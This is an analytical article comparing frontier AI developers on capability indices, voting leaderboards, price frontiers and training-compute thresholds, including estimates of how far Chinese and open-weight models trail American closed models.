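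The seven-week median also makes the lead seem to pass between developers more often than it did, because OpenAI was often replacing its own model. Between GPT-4's release and 9 June 2026, OpenAI held first place for 1,014 of 1,183 days, or about 86 percent. Anthropic held it for 124 days and Google for 45. OpenAI had led this index since December 2025, although Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026 that the leading developers changed places every month.

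Google's two leads lasted about three weeks each, and the first may have depended on OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI presented results for o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, when it scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The released model was not identical to the one OpenAI had presented. Counting days in first place understates Google's performance, because it was often a close second or third. In February 2026 its Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.6 points below the leader, or between five and six weeks behind.

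GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which was then two months old. That was a typical gain for two months, although GPT-5 disappointed many commentators.

The gap between first and second place can be very small. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a technology news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A few weeks later, Epoch AI published data with its analysis of GPT-4 that put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Fable 5 led again, 162.5 to 161.7. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions that seven newly added benchmarks had begun to feed into Epoch AI's index, and refitting the index can easily reverse a gap that small even if neither model changes.

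Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), an article by Le Recul, a French site that checks claims about AI, reported that the two models were level at 53 on the current version of Artificial Analysis' index. Many comparisons put Anthropic ahead by 66 to 61, but the article pointed out that those scores came from an outdated version.

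Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data puts Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, 8 points above Astra's score in September. This latest jump took under three months, while a gain of that size usually takes more than six. Some of it may come from another refit, since GPT-4 scores 122 in the same chart instead of 126. Globaia counts 12 changes of leading laboratory since March 2023. Nine of the changes in the table above came by June 2026, so the lead seems to have begun moving between companies more quickly.

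### How far behind each laboratory has been

Estimates from February 2026, using a version of the index with 37 benchmarks, give each developer's smallest and largest distance from the frontier since 2024:

| Developer | Closest, in months | Furthest, in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 ahead (Dec 2024) | 5.7 behind (Sep 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 behind (May 2024) |
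| xAI | 1.0 behind (Jul 2025) | 11.5 behind (Apr 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 behind (Feb 2025) | 7.1 behind (Feb 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 behind (Jan 2025) | 11.9 behind (Dec 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 behind (Jul 2025) | 10.0 behind (Apr 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 behind (Jul 2024) | 17.8 behind (Feb 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 behind (Jul 2024) | 19.5 behind (Feb 2026) |

"Frontier" here means a straight line fitted through the leading models, so a developer can be ahead of it. A developer falls back a month relative to the line every month until it releases a new model, then jumps forward. This is how Anthropic could have its best and worst figures in the same month, just after and just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company that releases rarely will have a poor worst figure even if its engineers are keeping pace. The figures also depend on which date counts as the release. xAI's 11.5 months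 run up to April 2025, when outside developers could first use Grok 3 in their own software, but xAI had announced the model in February.

The index may underrate Claude. A statistical breakdown of the benchmark results found two main patterns. The larger was general capability, since a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. The second, which its discoverers called "Claudiness", set Anthropic's models apart from the rest. Because the index gives each model a single number, it leaves out most of the second pattern, including whatever Claude models are distinctively good at.

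Later results fit this objection. In September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* computed separate indices for the two kinds of task. Astra led overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Someone who mostly cares about software engineering would have put Anthropic more than two months ahead, while the general index had it behind. I don't think this makes the general index wrong, because any single number must weigh mathematics against programming somehow, but it is a good reason not to treat lags of a month or two as real.

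Epoch AI warns that the figures may overstate the performance of open-weight models, whose developers seem to tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. The figures for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta's earlier models may therefore be too high.

### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Meta was in the leading group in July 2024, when the largest version of its open-weight Llama 3.1 scored 129.0, one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The five-month gap in the table is measured from the fitted line, which was well above the scores of the models then on sale.) Nine months later, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 133.0 when Gemini 2.5 Pro had 144.6. The gap had grown to about nine months, and DeepSeek had reached Maverick's score the previous December.

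Llama 4 trailed the leader by 11.6 points, largely because Meta missed the change to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model, scored 137.6, which was 4.6 points above Llama 4 and about 7 points below the leader. Meta also embarrassed itself by entering a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a public ranking, where it came second, but releasing a different version.

In the summer of 2025 Meta started again with a new laboratory led by Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI. Meta released no competitive model until Muse Spark in April 2026, so its lag grew to 19.5 months. Muse Spark scored 152.6, which put it about five months behind the leader. By September, a later version had 48 points in Artificial Analysis' ranking, compared with 53 for the two leaders and 47 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta had dropped out of the leading group and come most of the way back in about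 a year, at a cost few companies could have afforded.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, needed about two years to arrive. In July 2025 Grok 4 scored 146.9, only 0.6 points below the leader. Epoch AI's estimate, which it labels speculative, is that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train it, more than seven times its equally speculative figure for GPT-5. If that is even roughly right, xAI made up for its late start largely with hardware. It has never led the index, and by August 2026 Grok 4.6 was about five months behind.

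DeepSeek closed the gap faster than either of them. It was almost a year behind in December 2024, and within four weeks it released V3 and then R1, which scored 3 points less than o1. But it also fell back afterwards. Its V4-Pro model was about ten months behind in April 2026, and an update reduced that to about six in August. DeepSeek had released a reasoning model within months of OpenAI, but neither it nor xAI kept up with every later advance.

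### Unreleased models and rival rankings

These dates are for released models, and a company's best internal model may be months ahead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its public release. In April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead, Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find software vulnerabilities. Outside testers had no access to its successor, Mythos 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, so nobody could rank it independently.

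The evaluation group METR got a rare look inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been rising by about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the index, but have risen by about 29 a year since October 2025. If every developer is now moving at that pace, a gap of 7.5 points represents about three months of progress instead of six. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders have no matching figures for OpenAI or Google, so they can't tell who leads in unreleased models, which matter most to anyone worried about a decisive advantage.

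Even a released model's score can partly reflect another model's answers. Fable 5 has safeguards that block some requests, and testers must either count a blocked request as a failure or pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found blocked requests in roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index.

The leader also varies with the test. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked Fable 5.2 first. It cost $26.54 a task, the most of the 73 models with a listed cost. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but thought it was bad at software engineering.

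Google led a third ranking, Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the week of 16 to 22 November, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, Meta's Muse Wonder fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, a 24-point difference means voters would prefer Carbon to Fable 5.2 about 53 percent of the time. Fable 5.2 also tied with Claude Opus 4.6, a February model that scores far lower on the Epoch index. Most people's questions are probably too easy to tell the best models apart.

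In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index.

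## How far behind the United States is China?

By most published estimates, the best Chinese models in 2026 came out roughly two to eight months after American models of similar ability. The estimates differ because they are based on different models, tests, and start dates.

Epoch AI compared each country's best models on its capability index, using data up to December 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports the figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which came from a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. In July the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated where Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 stood on two indices (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*,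 2026).

Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared their hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry later did the same for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) measured general ability.

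| Date | Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to Dec 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023, general index | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Apr 2026 | Stanford, in Caixin Global | Top Chinese and American models, people's votes | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models of 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
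| Jul 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Jul 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, two general indices | 1.5 months on one, 5.3 on the other |
| Oct 2026 | Barry | Open-weight GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general index | 93 days |

The open-weight estimates are a fair guide to China in 2026, because the strongest Chinese model was usually open-weight. In Epoch AI's data from May, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2. The estimates are a worse guide to earlier years, when American companies sometimes had the best open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed models when it came out. This probably helps explain why an October 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found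 that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, when Chinese models trailed by an average of seven.

By December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier. China was about three months ahead of the United States in models that anyone can download.

### Which model, and from what date

For Kimi K3.1 Pro alone, the lag can defensibly be put at 52, 64 or 93 days. The model scores 337 on the index that Raschka used, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Customers could use K3.1 Pro 52 days later, on 23 October, and Moonshot published the weights after 64 days, on 4 November. Raschka counted again on 3 December and got 93 days. Of the three figures, 52 days best measures how far behind Moonshot's engineers are. The 64-day figure is more relevant to concerns about what anyone can download, and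 the 93-day figure describes the state of the market in early December.

The gap can look very different from one month to the next, because it grows until the next Chinese release. China could accurately have been described as nearly caught up in October and well behind in December. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models for two months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another. 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) described people in China asking whether their country's models were finished. On Artificial Analysis' main index, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro reduced the gap to three points, scoring 55 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later the gap was 11 or 12 points again, according to EconoTimes'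 *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though a revision of the index may account for some of that change.

CAISI's figure of eight months also depends on the choice of DeepSeek. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but it may not have evaluated the best one. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier. In Epoch AI's May data, K2.6 was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to reach its score, whereas V4 Pro was about ten months behind on Epoch AI's index. The five-month figure is uncertain, since K2.6's score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. CAISI later found GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. So eight months seems right for DeepSeek in the spring of 2026 but too long for China as a whole.

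A lag in months is also a poor guide to the difference in ability. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were behind by an average of four months and 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement. The lag was only four months because the leading models had recently been improving so quickly. In July the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, fewer months than its predecessors, but added that "the months are denser now".

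All these figures measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and it can be much longer. Using trends up to July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that chip shortages and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to as much as nine months.

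### Which tests

Kimi K3's estimated lag depends heavily on the index. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July, about a month and a half behind the American model with the same score. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, which meant a lag of 5.3 months. Agents and short programming problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis' index, and K3 is very good at both. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to hard problems, and K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions.

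A company choosing a programming assistant has reason to care more about the shorter lag. People who fear that the leader will gain a decisive advantage have reason to care more about the longer one, because they worry about what a model can do at its limit. Extending the trends in both indices, scaling01 found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' index but never on Epoch AI's. Neither projection is reliable, but both are based on the same companies' models over the same period.

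CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show the same pattern within a single evaluation:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
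| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's technical report covers tests on which V4 does well, and by those figures V4 was about as capable as American models that were two months old. The report includes none of the last three benchmarks, on which V4 does badly. DeepSeek could not have included PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private, but developers everywhere have a motive to publish their best results. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, of which 24 tested vision or agents and none tested hacking, biology or very long documents. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35, which is mainly evidence that K3 is good at what Moonshot chose to measure.

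Two things seem to make the gap look smaller on well-known public tests. Both models score 90 percent or more on the first three benchmarks in the table, which leaves little room for a difference. Developers can also train on public questions or very similar ones, perhaps unintentionally. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Training on familiar questions would produce this difference, but the same difference would appear if people who build private tests tend to choose more unusual tasks, and the post's totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

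### How CAISI turns scores into a lag

CAISI's evaluators use a simpler version of the formula behind Epoch AI's index. They leave out the slopes and apply it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, so a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the better model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

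The evaluators set this scale so that a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so their odds differ by a factor of 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it 12.5 times out of 13.5, or about 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek's model solves a task 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58 percent of the time.

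Statistical error hardly changes the 93 percent figure. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, so the true difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, which gives a range of 91 to 94 percent. A later evaluation by the same centre used a slightly different scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. On that scale, the odds would differ by a factor of 14, and the result would still be about 93 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described that scale as a tenfold jump in the *probability* of solving a task, which is impossible if the weaker model solves the task more than a tenth of the time.

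Assuming that one number can describe a model causes larger errors. DeepSeek's model scored 46 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A 12.5-fold difference in odds would put GPT-5.5 at about 91 percent, but it scored 79. A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, which pulls the models' total scores closer together, and a model can be stronger in some fields than in others. CAISI's evaluators weighted the five fields equally. If they had given mathematics more weight, the measured gap would have been smaller.

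To estimate the lag in months, they plotted the scores of leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and fitted a straight line to each country's scores. The American line was about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. GPT-5, the American model closest to V4 Pro in ability, was then eight months old, which supports the estimate.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the government wants to win the AI race. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called it dangerous to rely on foreign AI. CAISI's staff designed two of the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst, PortBench and the hacking test, and outsiders can't check PortBench.

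There are good reasons to believe the result anyway. The evaluators committed to their set of tests before seeing any scores, and they confirmed that they were running V4 properly by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. They also published a result in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. V4 also did badly on the abstract puzzles, which the independent ARC Prize Foundation wrote. Epoch AI, which does not answer to Lutnick, placed V4 even further behind.

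CAISI has sometimes been harsher than other evaluators, though. It found Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 (CAISI, 2025). On Epoch AI's index, the two models were 6.5 points apart, or about five months of progress at the usual rate.

### Why "2.7 percent" means very little

Stanford's figure comes from a completely different kind of scale. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the voting with 1,503 points, 2.7 percent more than the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. This implies a score of about 1,464 for the Chinese model. The ratings work like those in chess (named "Elo" after their inventor), and only the difference between two ratings matters. The expected share of votes for the leader is

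1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

So voters would prefer Claude's answer to the Chinese model's in about 56 percent of comparisons, a real but small advantage.

The percentage is meaningless because this scale, like Epoch AI's, has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any predictions, but it would shrink the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 instead would increase it to 8.4 percent. Calculated the same way from CAISI's scores, GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek would be 57 percent, which is just as meaningless.

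If the two snapshots are comparable, the American lead on this measure grew from about 6 points in February 2025 to 39 points thirteen months later, although Caixin Global described the gap as having "largely closed". The February difference is calculated from an AI-generated digest printed with Caixin's article, which gives DeepSeek's R1 1,400 points and puts it 0.4 percent behind OpenAI's o1.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of ability. Most people can't check a difficult answer, so they may vote for one that is confident, friendly and well laid out. Meta's specially tuned version of Llama 4 suggests that developers can exploit this. It is unclear whether this favours China, because American companies can do the same. But voting on style makes polished models score more alike, which shrinks the measured gap.

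Some of the excitement about Kimi K3 also came from votes. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests run by Arena, whose rankings come from such votes. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 had caught up at building web pages and was level with Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, but it was some way behind in other skills.

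### Hacking, and models nobody has released

K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. Within a week of its announcement, British and American government testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models used an average of 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, while K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best two American models completed it six and seven times.

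In October, a DeepSeek model ranked second in the world in Artificial Analysis' cybersecurity ranking, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). This result is very different from the government testers' findings, and refusals may explain part of the difference. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but closed American models often refuse ordinary customers who ask them to attack something. A ranking that counts refusals as failures would favour Chinese models, whose safeguards did little to stop the government testers.

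K3.1 Pro then did much better than K3. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 performed about equally well on three new simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June, so Moonshot was between four and five months behind. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview, and scaling01 had not expected a Chinese model to reach Mythos Preview's general level until 2027. That forecast was too pessimistic about China, at least in hacking.

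Almost every estimate of the gap leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and the public could not use a model of the same class until June. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks that American companies test theirs for safety much more thoroughly before release, and that this alone could add a month to the true gap.

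The same analyst suspected in July that K3 looked so close only because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back better models. Both companies released stronger models within seven weeks, which fits that suspicion, although they may not have finished those models until August. The published lags are therefore probably too short, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Chips, money, power and users

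Apart from model quality, the United States doesn't lead China on every measure. The figures below for data centres, investment and research come from Caixin Global's digest of Stanford's report.

| Measure | Who leads | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | United States, by a lot | 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country |
| Private investment, 2025 | United States, by a lot | $285.9 billion, 23 times China's total |
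| Electricity supply | China | More than twice as much generation |
| Notable models, 2025 | United States | 50, compared with 30 |
| Most-cited research | China | 41 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021 |
| Adoption | Unclear | China's open-weight models have spread quickly, but downloads miss most use |

The compute used to train particular models is more informative than a count of data centres, which treats a small server hall and a giant training cluster as equals. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking. It also estimates that GPT-5 took 16 times as much compute and xAI's Grok 4 about 120 times as much, though it labels these figures speculative. Yet K2 Thinking scored 145 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 147 for Grok 4. Chinese developers have done well with few chips, whether through ingenuity or copying.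 The American lead in chips is also less secure than it looks, because factories in Taiwan make the advanced ones.

The 23-to-1 ratio in private investment exaggerates the difference in spending. Private investment here is mostly what investors put into companies, so it excludes state money and what firms such as Alibaba and Google spend on their own data centres. The digest puts Chinese government funds at $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. That is about $8 billion a year, compared with Chinese private investment of roughly $12 billion in 2025. Even with state money added to the Chinese total, American investors spent many times more.

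China's advantage in electricity will matter more if its developers get enough chips to use it. A country with plenty of power may still lack the chips to train a frontier model, and an American company that has the chips may have to wait for a grid connection.

Adoption is the hardest of these to judge. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, according to CAISI, although they started from a low base. But better models don't always get more downloads. In its first month Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, got only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's weaker open-weight model gpt-oss. Download counts also exclude everyone who uses a closed model through a website or app, and one company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

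In research, China leads in the total number of publications, citations and patents granted, while the United States has more high-impact patents. The American position depends partly on attracting people from abroad, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in 2025 alone.

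## How many frontier developers are there?

On 1 July 2026 there were two frontier developers if a developer had to be within three months of the best model, three if it had to be within six months, and at least nine if it had to be within twelve. Counts based on price, training compute or the law range from two to about a dozen.

### Developers close to the best model

The capability scores that Epoch AI published in early July 2026 can be used to calculate how far behind each developer is. A developer's lag starts on the first date that any company had a model scoring at least as high as the developer's best released model, and ends on 1 July. Meta's best released model, Muse Spark, scored 154.6. OpenAI had passed that score with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, so Meta was 202 days, or 6.6 months, behind. OpenAI's lag is zero because it had the best model.

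| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Someone first reached that score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | 0 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 23 Apr 2026 | 2.3 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 Feb 2026 | 4.8 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 11 Dec 2025 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 18 Nov 2025 | 7.4 |
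| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 18 Nov 2025 | 7.4 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 18 Nov 2025 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro | 149.7 | 7 Aug 2025 | 10.8 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 7 Aug 2025 | 10.8 |

Small differences in score can change the six-month count. Google is within the cutoff and Meta outside it because of half a point, although the plausible range for each of their scores is more than ten points wide. In late May, Epoch AI's index scored Muse Spark at 155.1, which put Meta less than four months behind. Five weeks later the same model was more than six months behind, partly because time had passed and partly because Epoch AI had refitted the index.

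Much of each lag is also time since the leader last improved. Anthropic's lag is 2.3 months, but the difference in scores is only 0.3 points, which is effectively a tie. If we count lags only up to 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the counts change from two, three and nine to three, seven and nine. Including the time since then is right for measuring how old a developer's technology is, but leaving it out is better for judging how much progress separates two developers. With that time left out, all the Chinese companies in the table except DeepSeek were within six months of the leader.

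The number of close rivals had hardly grown in a year. For 1 July 2025, the calendar method also gives two developers within three months and three within six, though Google was then second and Anthropic third. But the group just behind them has grown. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote in July that one or two laboratories at a time had led its index for most of the period since late 2022. Since early June, four others had come within ten points of first place: Moonshot, Meta, Z.ai and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI).

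By December, two newcomers were close to the cut-offs. According to Raschka's figures, Moonshot just missed the three-month cut-off, while Amazon met the six-month cut-off but would drop out within a week unless it released something better.

Ranking developers by votes gives yet another group. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Arena leaderboard ratings from March 2026, in which Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, which is close to a tie. xAI came second in these ratings but last in the table above, so I doubt that close ratings from voters are much evidence of who is at the frontier.

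### The OECD's economic frontier

Most buyers don't need the best model, and they care about price. The OECD's *Developments in artificial intelligence markets* (2025) therefore introduces an "AI economic frontier", which shows the best quality available at each price.

To draw it, they give each model a quality score, which is a weighted average of common benchmarks, and a price per token (a word or fragment of a word). Developers charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes. According to the OECD's *AIKoD data*, the formula for combining the two is

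price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × r

where r is an adjustment for reasoning models, presumably because they write a lot of extra text before they answer. If a model costs $2 per million tokens of input and $12 per million of output, its combined price is $4.50 when r is 1 and $10.50 when r is 3. Where several cloud companies sell the same model, the economists average their prices.

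They then keep only the cheapest model at or above each level of quality. Suppose four models score 60, 50, 48 and 30, and cost $10, $2, $3 and 10 cents respectively. The model that scores 48 is off the frontier, because the one that scores 50 costs less. The other three are on it, including the one that scores 30, because no cheaper model is as good.

The number of developers with models on this frontier rose from two in about 2023 to eight by April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The OECD tracked 9 language-model developers offering 22 models in January 2024, and 47 offering 453 models in April 2026. The average therefore rose from between two and three models per developer to nearly ten. A model usually stays on the frontier for only a few months, and prices are falling.

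The economic frontier has become more crowded, but a company can qualify with one small, cheap model that is years behind in ability, so the eight companies are not necessarily all close to having the best model. The measure also leaves out anything that isn't generally on sale. The OECD's economists note that Anthropic gives its Mythos models only to selected companies, and they worry that such early access could give those companies an unfair advantage. Despite the rising count, they call the market "highly oligopolistic".

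### Organisations above a compute threshold

A threshold for training compute looks more objective because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of benchmarks, but developers seldom publish how much compute they used. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their largest models or how long they trained them.

If a developer does publish a model's size, outsiders can estimate the compute by assuming about six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives

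6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

For other models, Epoch AI estimates the compute from what is known about the developer's chips or from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested the benchmark method on models whose compute they knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

By mid-2025 they had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations, from 12 organisations. Raising the threshold shrinks the list quickly:

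| Estimated training compute | Organisations | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10^25 | 12 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection | ByteDance, Z.ai, Huawei | Mistral (France), Aramco (Saudi Arabia) |
| At least 2 × 10^25 | 8 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | ByteDance, Z.ai | Mistral |
| At least 5 × 10^25 | 5 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | None | None |
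| At least 10^26 | 2 | Anthropic, xAI | None | None |

The last row is a minimum because Epoch AI gives no figure for eight of the 33 models, all eight from OpenAI or Google, and some of these might be above 10^26. Its figure for Anthropic is speculative. Meta is in the third row only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI counted before Meta had finished training it.

Compute is a poor guide to ability when developers differ in how efficiently they use it. The list includes Aramco, an oil company, but not DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and V4 Pro, from April 2026, took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24, just below the lowest threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was also below it, at 5.8 × 10^24.

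The number of organisations above 10^25 rose from one in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to three by the end of that year and twelve by mid-2025. This count can't fall, because it includes every organisation that has ever crossed the threshold. Inflection still counts, although Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 and it stopped competing at the frontier.

A fixed threshold also gets easier to reach every year. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the researchers assume that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. A threshold that only the largest run can reach today would then require about a fifth of the largest run's compute next year, and less than a twentieth the year after. They projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. (These are models, and one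 company may train several.)

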